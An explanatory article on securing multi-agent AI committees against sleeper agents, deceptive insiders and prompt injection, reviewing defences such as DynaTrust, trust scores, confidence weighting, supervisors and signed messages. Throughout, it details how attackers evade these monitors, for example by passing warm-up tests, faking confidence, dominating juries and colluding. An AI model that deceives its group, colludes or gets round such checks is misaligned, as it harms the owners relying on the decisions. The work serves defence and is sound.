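| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| February 2022 | Lasse Collin, the maintainer, accepts a change from Jia Tan |
| April–June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to appoint a new maintainer |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly, without needing Collin to accept them |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a new version and redirects bug reports from a Google testing service |
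| January 2024 | Jia Tan gains control of the project's web page |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor |
| March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, discovers it |

Jia Tan needed 14 months to gain direct access to the code and then waited another 14 before using it to attack. The early changes still look harmless, so a reputation score based on them would have been high and correct. The accounts that pressed Collin were probably fakes, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. The attacker seems to have used these Sybil identities to demand a promotion for an account with a genuine record.

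The promotion also weakened the checks on Jia Tan, who received bug reports and decided what went into each release. Part of the backdoor was in test files that nobody was likely to read closely, and another part was in the release package but not in the public source code. Release packages often contain extra files, so the added file did not stand out. After the discovery, Arch Linux began building the program from the public source instead.

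The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved long preparation, but of a different kind. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that the hackers spent months infiltrating the company's systems. They used a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools before they took the money, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the interview targeted a software engineer and attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

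The hackers spent those months getting inside, not building a good record there. Binance had presumably already given the AI tool its access, so the hackers could take over that access without earning it. They deceived a human, as happened in the XZ case, and the reports describe the AI tool as compromised rather than persuaded over time. The danger for a defender is similar, because a hijacked agent keeps its good record.

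### Watching for agents that turn

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence of the same name against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them harmful. The system inspects every instruction that one agent sends another. A small language model lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury of other agents with relevant expertise. Each juror votes on whether the instruction is harmful, and the system weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.

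The result then changes the sender's own trust score, a version of the beta score that counts failures far more than successes. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of the old memories.

Li and colleagues tested this on programming tasks with four agent frameworks and five language models. They turned some agents into sleepers and mixed five ordinary tasks with every attack.

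| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Cut an agent off after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures leave out the roughly 7% of attacks that the language models refused without help. An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7%. DynaTrust blocked almost as many attacks as the strict rule and completed far more work, so forgiving occasional failures was worthwhile here.

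Li and colleagues also ran the system without the trust history. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, it still blocked about 80% of attacks, though it wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary tasks. The history helped, but most of the protection came from checking what agents were asking for at the time.

The test is less informative about slowly earned trust than its subject suggests. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1.0, so the sleepers had no trust to earn. They also did only five ordinary tasks for each attack, which gave them little time to build a record, and none did a hundred small jobs before betraying the group once over something important.

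With a tolerant score, an attacker can stay in the group long after its first attack. In a 100-turn demonstration, the sleeper attacked as early as turn 7, but its score did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69. DynaTrust could block individual instructions in the meantime, but the agent remained a member. A longer record of successes could protect an attacker even more. Under the earlier rule that counts each failure as twenty, an agent with 98 successes falls below 0.3 only at its twelfth failure.

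An agent above the threshold can regain trust by behaving well, but one that falls below it is permanently replaced by a clean copy. In the demonstration, the copy had a score of about 0.95 within three turns. Replacing the agent makes sense if an attacker has corrupted its memory, but the copy will be just as dangerous if the fault lies in the language model. Xu and colleagues cite work by Evan Hubinger and others in which harmful behaviour planted in a model survived standard safety training.

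An agent can also exploit the jury, because a good record gives it more say over which instructions are judged harmful. Suppose three jurors have equal trust scores. Two are honest and report a confidence of 0.5, while the third is a sleeper and reports 1. The sleeper then holds half the voting weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could dominate the jury in one area of expertise.

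### Keeping permissions separate from reputation

A safer arrangement lets a good record increase an agent's influence as an adviser but never its permissions, which depend on the current task. The chair agent may sign a contract because the committee has just chosen a supplier, not because it handled the last fifty contracts correctly. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task requires. Xu and colleagues recommend this principle for agents' use of tools.

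For the committee, the rules might look like this.

| Action | Effect of a good record | Limit that applies to every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on a supplier | More trust weight | No peer's weight may exceed 0.2 |
| Reading supplier documents | None | Only for this purchase, and only until the vote |
| Signing the contract | None | One signature, for the chosen supplier at the agreed price |
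| Opening personnel records | None | A person must approve it |

The influence of an agent's advice needs a limit too, because an agent with enough influence can get others to use their permissions on its behalf. Suppose each committee member sets its trust weights in proportion to its peers' scores. If the security agent has a score of 0.99 and the other five peers are newcomers with scores of 0.5, the security agent's weight is 0.99 / (0.99 + 2.5), or about 0.28, which is above the committee's takeover threshold of 0.255.

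Ordinary software should enforce the limits on actions. The purchasing system can compare the supplier, price and date on a contract with those in the permission, and refuse the contract if they differ. It should not accept the chair agent's assurance that they match, however reliable that agent has been.

The limits also have to apply to the total across an agent's tasks. Otherwise, an agent that may spend $100 at a time can spend $10,000 in a hundred steps. If the limit is $500 per task and the agent may have three tasks open at once, it can misspend at most $1,500 before someone reviews the results, whatever its score.

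A one-dollar job that involves reading the personnel database could do more damage than an overpriced contract, so the owner should also limit how many records an agent can read and require approval for anything irreversible.

Approvals can also fail. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. If the system approves requests automatically after two hours, an attacker could submit a dangerous one on a Friday evening. A short summary may also hide what a request involves, particularly when one agent's harmless-sounding task sets off actions by several others. A language model generated the paper's list of threats and an expert reviewed it, so these are plausible failures rather than recorded incidents.

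Nguyen and colleagues recommend requiring several approvers for risky actions and rejecting a request if nobody responds in time. In the committee's case, though, a rejection renews Alder's contract for a year, which is what Alder wants. The owner could arrange a one-month extension instead, so that a delayed approval doesn't lead to a year's renewal.

These limits make experienced agents less useful. A company can recover some of the benefit by checking a reliable agent's small, reversible tasks less often, while still checking some at random. The company also needs people with time to approve larger tasks. XZ Utils was an unpaid project with one overstretched maintainer, so requiring two people to approve each release might have stopped it from publishing any.

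The case for separating permissions from reputation rests more on this arithmetic than on experiments with attackers who earn trust slowly. But unlike a reputation score, limits on permissions work even if nobody can tell which agent will turn malicious.

An attacker may try to influence the decision about when to raise an agent's limit. The owner should record who asks for the agent to have wider access and why, and check whether the request's supporters are independent of the agent. Collin received several such requests about XZ Utils, and all of them may have come from the person who would benefit.

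## Choosing defences that act during a decision

Limiting permissions reduces what an attacker can do with a group's tools, but the group may still make a bad decision, such as choosing the wrong supplier. Most defences that act while the agents deliberate reduce the influence of suspect agents. They differ mainly in who identifies the suspects: the group's owner, the agents themselves, their listeners or an outside model. Signed messages instead establish who sent a message and where its content came from.

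### Testing agents on questions with known answers

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an attacker in a fully connected group gains influence through the trust weight its peers give it. Abedini and colleagues propose lowering that weight by testing the agents. The owner includes some questions whose answers it already knows and marks the first answer each agent gives, before its peers can influence it. The owner then attaches a trust score, which the agent cannot see, to every message the agent sends. The other agents are told to add up the trust behind each option and follow the high-trust consensus, even when a simple majority disagrees.

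In the warm-up version, the agents answer ten test questions before the real work starts. Each agent's score is its accuracy squared, and it stays fixed from then on. Squaring widens the relative gap between good and bad agents, since 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64 and 20% gives 0.04. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. A combined version uses both methods.

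If trust weights are proportional to scores, an attacker with a score of 0.04 among five honest agents with scores of 0.64 each gets 0.04 / (0.04 + 5 × 0.64), or about 1%, of each committee member's trust. Equal weights would give it 17%.

The table shows how often honest agents abandoned a correct initial answer. In the last two columns, the attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then starts lying.

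| Language model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker passes | Combined, attacker passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 12% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

The warm-up version works well if the attacker fails the test but makes things much worse if it passes. Suppose the committee's honest agents each get 70% of the warm-up questions right, for a score of 0.49, and the attacker gets them all right. The attacker's trust weight is then 1 / (1 + 5 × 0.49), or 0.29, which is above the committee's takeover threshold of 0.255. The instruction to follow highly trusted agents probably adds to the damage.

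The combined version repairs most of the harm that the fixed scores caused, but on average it leaves the group no safer than with no defence, and three of the five models did worse with it than without any defence. Abedini and colleagues nevertheless call it an effective countermeasure. The sparse version has no warm-up to exploit, but the published tests did not include an attacker that adapts.

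The adaptive attacker knew which questions were part of the warm-up, which is a generous assumption. But an insider that lies only about Birch doesn't need to know this, because it would get a perfect score on a test based on past purchases. It could also give the right first answer, which is the only one the owner marks, and then appear to change its mind during the discussion.

The defence also needs an owner who knows enough correct answers. A company can take these from old purchases only if someone has established which supplier was the right choice.

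### Following the most confident agent

Confidence weighting doesn't need known answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CP-WBFT, a method in which each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

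Zheng and colleagues report success with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven, whereas the 3*f* + 1 bound allows only two. In one of their examples, six agents answer 18 to a mathematics problem with a confidence of 0.005. The seventh answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and this correct answer wins.

The result doesn't break the bound, because the six agents were weaker models rather than traitors, and they made honest mistakes, usually with low confidence. The test used ten questions per task, chosen so that the stronger model tended to be right and the weaker one wrong.

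Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. In the first, the agent states its confidence as a number. In fully connected groups, this method raised average accuracy from 70% to 90% on mathematics but only from 26% to 30% on a safety test. The second method uses a small classifier to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations, and it raised accuracy from 14% to 100% on both tasks.

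An insider can lie about its confidence. Suppose six committee members prefer Cedar with a confidence of 0.9, and an insider claims a confidence of 1 in Birch. Under this rule, all six switch to Birch in one step. In an ordinary vote, the insider would have needed to persuade three of the six.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in a fully connected group of seven agents, one of which was dishonest and always reported a confidence of 1. Average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% on 30 commonsense questions and from 62% to 0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

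The attack faked stated confidence, so the classifier version has not been tested against lying agents. It would be harder to fool with words alone, but whoever runs it needs access to the model's internals. If the agents belonged to several companies, each company would have to report the reading for its own agent and could make it up.

### Letting each listener filter what it hears

Lee and colleagues propose a method that ignores what senders claim about their own reliability. In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent first answers alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. Each round then has four steps:

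1. Every agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent works through the problem itself and scores every answer it received.
3. It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards up to *F* of them, starting with the lowest. *F* is the number of unreliable neighbours the designers want to withstand.
4. It reconsiders its own answer in light of those it kept and their scores.

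Suppose *F* is 2 and the cost agent rates its own answer 0.7 and its peers' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It discards the answers rated 0.3 and 0.2 and keeps the other four. If it had rated its own answer 0.1, it would have discarded none, so an agent with little confidence in its own answer gets little protection.

SAC has no leader to corrupt. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes how several malicious leaders in a row can cause a long delay in a leader-based agreement protocol, because each one fails to win a majority and the protocol has to start again with a new leader.

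Filtering requires enough connections, because an agent that hears only from a hub has nothing left if it discards the hub's message. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (*F* + 1)-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. A fully connected group of seven meets this condition for *F* up to 3.

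Under these conditions, any answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer, including its own. The guarantee covers only scores, so a kept answer may still be false, and the honest agents may still end up with different answers.

The table compares SAC with confidence weighting in fully connected groups of seven agents. In the last row, the group had three attackers and four honest agents. In the other rows, it had one attacker, two weaker honest agents and four stronger ones, and the table gives the accuracy of the four stronger agents.

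| Test and stronger model | Before discussion | After SAC | After confidence weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 81% | 78% | 50% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| Commonsense, GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 17% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 67% | 0% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 93% | 10% |

The first column comes from the SAC runs, and the confidence-weighting runs started within about four points of it. SAC clearly did better than confidence weighting, but discussion did not always help. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, the four honest agents were right on every problem before the discussion, so an immediate vote would have gone 4 to 3 for the right answer each time. Six rounds of SAC reduced the honest agents' accuracy to 93%.

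The attackers were also unusually easy to spot. They sent a weak model's stored response to an unrelated question instead of arguing for a chosen wrong answer. A listener that works through the problem should give such a response a low score. An insider with a plausible case for Birch would be a much harder test.

SAC assumes that listeners can judge an answer by thinking about it. That is reasonable for mathematics, but the integration agent cannot work out by reasoning alone whether Birch passed an audit. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may discard its correct peers and stay wrong.

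The method needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls to a language model for *n* agents and *T* rounds. For seven agents and six rounds, that is 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote without discussion. The committee's two rounds would take 35 calls.

### Adding an outside supervisor

A model outside the group can also remove suspected malicious models before the discussion starts. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built groups from five models with different specialities, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, and added one malicious model. They produced malicious models by giving them hostile instructions, altering their activations, training them on wrong answers, or using reinforcement learning that rewarded bad responses.

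Across eight ways of combining models, the malicious member lowered performance by an average of 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety. The damage depended heavily on how the models worked together. The average score fell by up to 35% in one system, where a router picks a single model to answer each question, but by at most about 5% in debate.

The defence uses a supervisor that scores every model's first response and disables the models with the lowest scores. This happens before the models start to collaborate, whereas DynaTrust screens instructions throughout a task. Yang and colleagues tried two supervisors: an ordinary language model acting as judge, and a reward model, which is trained to rate responses. They also tried versions without a supervisor. In debates, for example, the models voted on which members to exclude.

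Yang and colleagues report that these methods recovered 95.31% of initial performance on average, and that the supervisors alone recovered 96.8%. These figures are the final score as a share of the original score, so they don't measure how much of the damage the defences undid. In one safety test, a router-based system scored 0.568 without a malicious model, 0.368 with one, and 0.541 after the supervising reward model intervened. The final score is 95% of the original, but the system had kept 65% with no defence, so the reward model undid 86.5% of the loss.

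Across the whole set of tests, the attacked systems kept about 84% of their original performance without a defence, counting any score above the original as 100%. Raising that to 95% undoes roughly 70% of the damage.

Some of the gain may not come from catching attackers. In one group that exchanged feedback, the score on school mathematics was 0.667 without a malicious model, 0.658 with one, and 0.723 with the judge. The judge may have also improved the group by removing honest models that were bad at mathematics.

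The judge was the same basic model that the group's members came from, so a useful supervisor doesn't have to be more capable than the group. A supervisor does add a single point of failure, because whoever controls it can disable any member. A supervisor that has read Birch's planted page may also remove the agents that doubt the page. An insider can get past the supervisor with a good first response, because the supervisor does not examine what the insider says later. Safety remained the hardest area, with an average recovery of 89% on one benchmark and about 75% in the worst case.

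### Signing messages and recording their sources

Judging agents helps little if an attacker can send messages in their names. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attach a cryptographic signature to each message and a provenance record that names the original agent, the task and every contributor. Recipients check the signature and set unsigned messages aside.

They tested this and three other defences on six agents that analyse financial documents. The attacker could plant text for the agents to read but did not control any agent. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

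| Defence | Through user input | Through tool outputs | Through messages between agents | Through the coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Screening text at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Alarms for unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
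| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signatures nearly eliminated attacks through messages but had no effect on malicious text in documents or tool outputs. Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The combined rates in the table average only about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types, which does not match the reported 4.2%. Either figure is a large improvement. Signing and screening added only 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds, though the screening also flagged 2.3% of harmless text.

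It is less clear why signing worked so well. In one of the attacks, a compromised agent puts malicious instructions in its own output, and it could presumably add a valid signature to that message. In *SMSR* (2026), a defence for agents' stored memories, signatures stopped every unsigned false memory, but attacks using false entries with valid signatures succeeded 93–100% of the time. A second defence cut this to 37.8%.

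A signed report of Birch's audit would likewise be no proof that the audit took place.

Telling agents to consider where instructions come from is a weaker substitute for a provenance record. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), adding a paragraph that told agents to prefer the original task when later additions contradicted it reduced the attack success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. The rate fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on invented authority, but did not fall in a scenario about leaking a secret. Stricter provenance checks also have drawbacks. *AGATE* (2026) reports that content-based checks have trouble when an agent rewrites a value or legitimately reuses earlier material, and both are normal in a committee.

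### Why these results do not form a ranking

We can't rank these defences by comparing 95.31% recovery with 4.2% attack success, because the studies measured different things and used different attackers.

| Defence | What the main figure counts | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scores | Honest agents that gave up a correct answer | An agent defending a wrong answer |
| Confidence weighting | Agents that ended with the correct answer | Weaker models making honest mistakes |
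| SAC | Agents that ended with the correct answer | Weaker models and unrelated responses |
| Outside supervisor | Performance as a share of its level without a malicious model | Models built to answer badly |
| Signed messages with three other defences | Attempts that made an agent exceed its role | Instructions planted in text |

A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk from an attacker that can try many times. If planted text succeeds 4.2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker that plants 20 texts has a 58% chance of at least one success, whereas an insider in a single committee vote gets only one attempt.

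The only direct comparison is between SAC and confidence weighting. SAC's designers ran it, using an attack that exploited a weakness SAC was built to avoid. The result is good evidence against relying on stated confidence, but provides little evidence about how SAC would compare with an outside supervisor.

### When the dissenting agent is right

Every defence that reduces an agent's influence can also reduce an honest agent's influence. Suppose the committee adds a filter that drops the agent whose view is furthest from the average. Birch's seller has planted its false audit page, the research agent has reported its contents, and the legal agent is an insider working for Birch. But the security agent has written to the named auditor and received the true audit, which Birch failed. The filter could drop the security agent because its view differs from the others'.

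Each agent estimates the probability that Birch meets the company's security requirements. The research, integration and legal agents say 80%, the reference and cost agents 75%, the chair agent 70% and the security agent 5%. The average is 66%. The filter drops the security agent, and the average rises to 77%. The committee has lost the only member with the true audit and become more confident in the false audit. The filter keeps the insider because its estimate is close to the others'.

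A more sophisticated filter can make the same mistake. *When Embedding-based Defenses Fail* (2026) examines defences that remove agents whose messages differ in meaning from the rest, and finds that attackers can evade them by writing messages that resemble honest ones. An honest agent with surprising news has no reason to disguise it, so these defences may remove the honest agent and keep the attacker.

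The defences described above would treat the security agent differently:

- With trust scores, even a perfect score of 1 would not be enough. If the other six agents each have 0.64, the trust behind Birch adds up to 3.84.
- With SAC, agents that believe the planted page would probably give the security agent's answer a low score and discard it.
- With confidence weighting, the security agent could win over the whole committee by being the most confident. The insider could do the same by claiming a confidence of 1.
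- An outside supervisor would probably disable the security agent if it had seen only the planted page.
- Signed messages would preserve the security agent's report and show that it came from the auditor, but would leave the committee to decide what to do with it.

A rule strict enough to exclude a lone attacker will also exclude a lone agent that is right, unless something other than disagreement distinguishes them. But a rule that lets one agent overturn the majority also lets an attacker overturn it.

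How strict to be depends on the cost of each mistake and on the chance *q* that the dissenter is right. Excluding it makes sense only if

*q* < cost of hearing out a wrong dissenter / (cost of hearing out a wrong dissenter + cost of silencing a right one)

Suppose checking a false objection costs the company $10,000 in delay, and giving personnel records to an unsafe supplier costs $500,000. The company should exclude a lone dissenter only if the chance that it is right is below 10 / 510, or about 2%.

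That chance, *q*, depends on where the majority got its information. If seven honest agents judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 75% of the time, a lone dissenter is right about 0.4% of the time. If the other six all repeat one source that is right 75% of the time, they provide no more evidence than the dissenter does, and *q* is 50%. If there is also a 50% chance that the dissenter is an insider that always lies, *q* is still about 17%. The vote is 6 to 1 in every case, so the committee can't distinguish these cases by counting votes and needs to check whether its sources are independent before it filters anyone.

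Checking a disputed claim is often better than choosing which agent to believe. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a chain in which an attacker deceived a worker agent that reported to an aggregator. The aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When it also received the original source, it made no errors, although the workers were still wrong.

In a more realistic system, errors fell from 15 in 40 runs to 3 when a verifier demanded a quotation from the original record. They fell to 1 when the verifier was only warned that stored information might be unreliable, but the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. In the committee's dispute, general suspicion would apply to both audits, whereas obtaining the report from the auditor would settle which is genuine.

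The committee can therefore apply different rules to an agent's influence and its evidence. A filter may lower an agent's trust weight, but any document the agent supplies stays in the record until someone checks it. Attackers could abuse this rule by raising endless objections. A fixed deadline for each check and a limit on how many checks each agent can request would reduce that risk.

### Which defences to choose first

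In a closed company team, one owner controls every agent and can make them all follow the same rules. The owner should start with signed messages, limits on tools and a record of sources, because ordinary software can enforce these at little cost. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* relays similar principles from a software consultancy, including the advice to trust nothing by default, even within an internal network.

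The owner should next collect a sealed vote before any discussion, to see whether talking changed a majority. It should then add trust scores, with unannounced test questions throughout the year instead of a single warm-up. An outside supervisor is useful for raising alarms, but a person should review its objections before it disables an agent. SAC is worth the extra calls mainly for questions that each agent can check for itself, such as a cost calculation.

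A group spanning several organisations may have no owner that everyone trusts to set the tests or choose the supervisor. Signatures matter even more here, because the members may later dispute who said what. Each organisation should hold its own signing keys, and the group should treat agents from the same organisation as likely to fail together. Letting each agent filter the messages it receives suits such a group better than central trust scores, provided the agents can all hear one another and judge the answers. For private facts, such as those in audits, the members should agree in advance on an outside party to check disputed documents. They should give no weight to an agent's self-reported confidence.

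In an open market, the main problem is that nobody knows how many separate parties are taking part. An attacker can exceed any value of *F* by registering more agents. A buyer should therefore begin by checking identities and choosing a small panel of agents whose owners it can verify. It can then require signed messages and original documents, and use its own supervisor to compare them. Trust scores are useful only after an identity becomes hard to replace. If the buyer can verify neither the agents nor their evidence, it can still take their suggestions, but it should not let their votes trigger a purchase.

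## Testing the defences and repairing a manipulated decision

The committee's owner can test a defence by planting an insider and seeing what changes. The test requires a set of past or invented purchases for which the owner already knows the right supplier.

### Running each case twice

The committee first decides each case with seven honest agents, then again with a planted insider in one seat. The models, instructions, documents, shortlist, speaking order, number of rounds and stored memories stay the same. The owner should repeat both runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The insider should also take each seat in turn, because a dishonest research agent can probably do more harm than a dishonest cost agent.

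The owner leaves the insider's seat out of the score in both runs. Otherwise, the insider's wrong vote would count as damage to the other agents' judgement. The owner records the official result, which includes that vote, in a separate column because the company would act on it.

Yan and colleagues used this paired design for their stories about the turnip, and two of its details are worth copying. First, the honest and deceptive runs should match in the vote that agents cast before hearing from anyone. A clear difference in that vote would mean that something besides the insider had changed. Second, a further run with an empty seat, in which the witness says nothing useful, separates the harm done by a lie from the harm done by losing a witness.

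The owner then repeats each pair of runs with the defence switched on. The honest run with the defence shows whether it silences honest agents when no manipulator is present.

| What to record | How to count it on the committee |
|---|---|
| Correct decision | At least four of the six scored agents choose the right supplier |
| Attacker's choice adopted | At least four choose the supplier the insider promotes |
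| No decision | No supplier gets four votes |
| Honest agents wrongly excluded | Honest agents that the defence removes or ignores, in both kinds of run |
| Cost | Model calls, minutes and human checks per decision |

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the second and third rows, and Birch and Alder want different failures.

### Why small tests mislead

If the insider fails in all 60 test cases and the cases are independent, the test rules out only success rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. With a true success rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 4.9%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 cases without a success. Running six cases ten times each doesn't count as 60 independent cases, because the six may all be easy to defend for the same reason.

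Comparing two defences takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the owner would need about 435 unpaired cases for each defence.

Pairing can reduce that number, because the owner can concentrate on the cases whose result changed. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, compared two memory systems this way on 81 matched cases. The systems tied in 64 cases, one did worse in 10, and the other did worse in 7. If the systems were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur 63% of the time, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. If an insider turned ten of the committee's correct decisions wrong and two wrong ones correct, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 3.9% of the time.

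### Letting the attacker adapt

A defence can pass hundreds of test cases and still fail against an attacker that changes its method. The warm-up trust scores, for example, protected groups until the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

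*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which researchers call an attacker "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, while an iterative-adaptive attacker improves its attack through repeated attempts. The committee's owner should test against both, because an insider may know the rules and an outsider can keep revising a web page.

A defence that blocks an attack once may fail if the attacker can retry even a few times. *CAITLYN* (2026) tests a system that builds up its own rules for detecting injected instructions. An attacker could rewrite each of 113 blocked attacks up to five times, learning only whether each version got through. The attacker got 38 through, or 60% of the 63 that could usefully be rewritten. The other 50 contained fixed text that the rules recognised and the attacker could not change. One update to the rules caught all 38 again but raised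 the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. This does not show how the updated rules would fare against five more attempts.

Whoever plays the attacker against the committee should get a full description of the defence and a fixed number of practice attempts with feedback. The owner then scores the attack on new cases and reports the success rate and the number of attempts.

### What TAMAS covers

Published benchmarks can supply attack cases, but they can't replace a test of the committee itself. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built 300 attack cases, 50 for each of six attacks, for groups of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They also included 100 harmless tasks. They tested ten models, the newest from 2025, in several arrangements.

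The table averages their results over the ten models for three arrangements in AutoGen, a toolkit for building groups of agents.

| Attack | Lead agent assigns work | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious instruction in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
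| One Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Collusion looks weak partly because the attack counted as a success only if both colluding agents carried out their harmful actions. With GPT-4o agents taking fixed turns, both did so in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. The 48% figure matters more if one action is enough to leak the personnel records.

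The figures for Byzantine agents are harder to interpret. A language model judged whether the Byzantine agent had caused each failure, without an honest run of the same task for comparison. GPT-4 agents taking fixed turns used only 31% of the tools that the harmless tasks required, so some of the failures attributed to the Byzantine agent may have been ordinary ones. The judge also agreed less with human reviewers on these cases than on prompt injection.

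Each model's result for one attack is based on 50 cases. When agents chose who went next, collusion never succeeded with two of the models, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 5.8%.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an insider that used only persuasion, and it failed with every model and arrangement. They suggest that current agents may resist pure persuasion. This result conflicts with the debate experiments, in which one persuasive agent caused many wrong answers. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent that can't be persuaded to take a harmful action might still choose the wrong supplier under persuasion. TAMAS did not test any defences.

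### Detecting agents that hide their intent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied insiders that stay polite, fluent and apparently cooperative. They ran groups of GPT-4o-mini agents with and without one of these insiders, using 100 questions from each of six tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and biography.

The detector AgentXposed starts by scoring each agent from 1 to 10 on six traits, including honesty, from the HEXACO model of human personality. If an agent's scores shift by more than one point on average, the detector sends it follow-up questions adapted from a police interrogation technique.

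The table covers groups that, like the committee, discuss as equals and then vote. Accuracy is averaged over the six tests, while the detection figures come only from discussions of MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Insider's method | Group accuracy | Insiders caught | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insider | 75.8% | – | – |
| Promoting a plausible but inferior answer | 67.2% | 73.8% | 81.9% |
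| Presenting invented facts as common knowledge | 57.0% | 67.5% | 78.3% |
| Shifting the group to a different question | 64.2% | 66.3% | 77.9% |
| Dragging out the discussion | 74.5% | 56.3% | 76.3% |

The delaying insider barely affected accuracy but made the groups use 56% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed this increase. The delaying insider was also the hardest to catch.

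The results in the last column would be much worse in ordinary use, because every discussion in the detection test contained an insider. The figures in the first attack row are consistent with 59 correct and 13 false accusations in 80 discussions. If the detector made false accusations at the same rate in honest discussions and only one discussion in a hundred had an insider, about 4% of its accusations would be correct. The committee's owner should therefore use such a detector to choose discussions to examine, rather than to decide which agents to expel.

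Xie and colleagues also tried two responses to an insider that promoted inferior answers. Removing the insider raised accuracy by around ten percentage points in several settings but lowered accuracy on programming, perhaps because the group had lost a worker. Reminding the insider of its proper role raised accuracy on programming by two to four points. A reminder might help with an agent that has picked up bad instructions, but an insider built to deceive could pretend to comply.

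### Attacks to add

Both benchmarks omit most of the ways to manipulate the committee. Some groups in Xie and colleagues' study vote, but the insider tries to persuade its peers rather than exploit the voting rule. Neither study includes reputation scores or a recommender, and the hostile agents have no good record to exploit. The owner can fill these gaps with test cases like the following.

| Target | Test case |
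|---|---|
| Votes | Add fake voters, and have the insider search for a false ballot that pays |
| Trust scores | Give Birch twelve ratings of 100 from customers with one owner |
| Recommendations | Leave the best supplier off the shortlist, or show one agent's messages twice |
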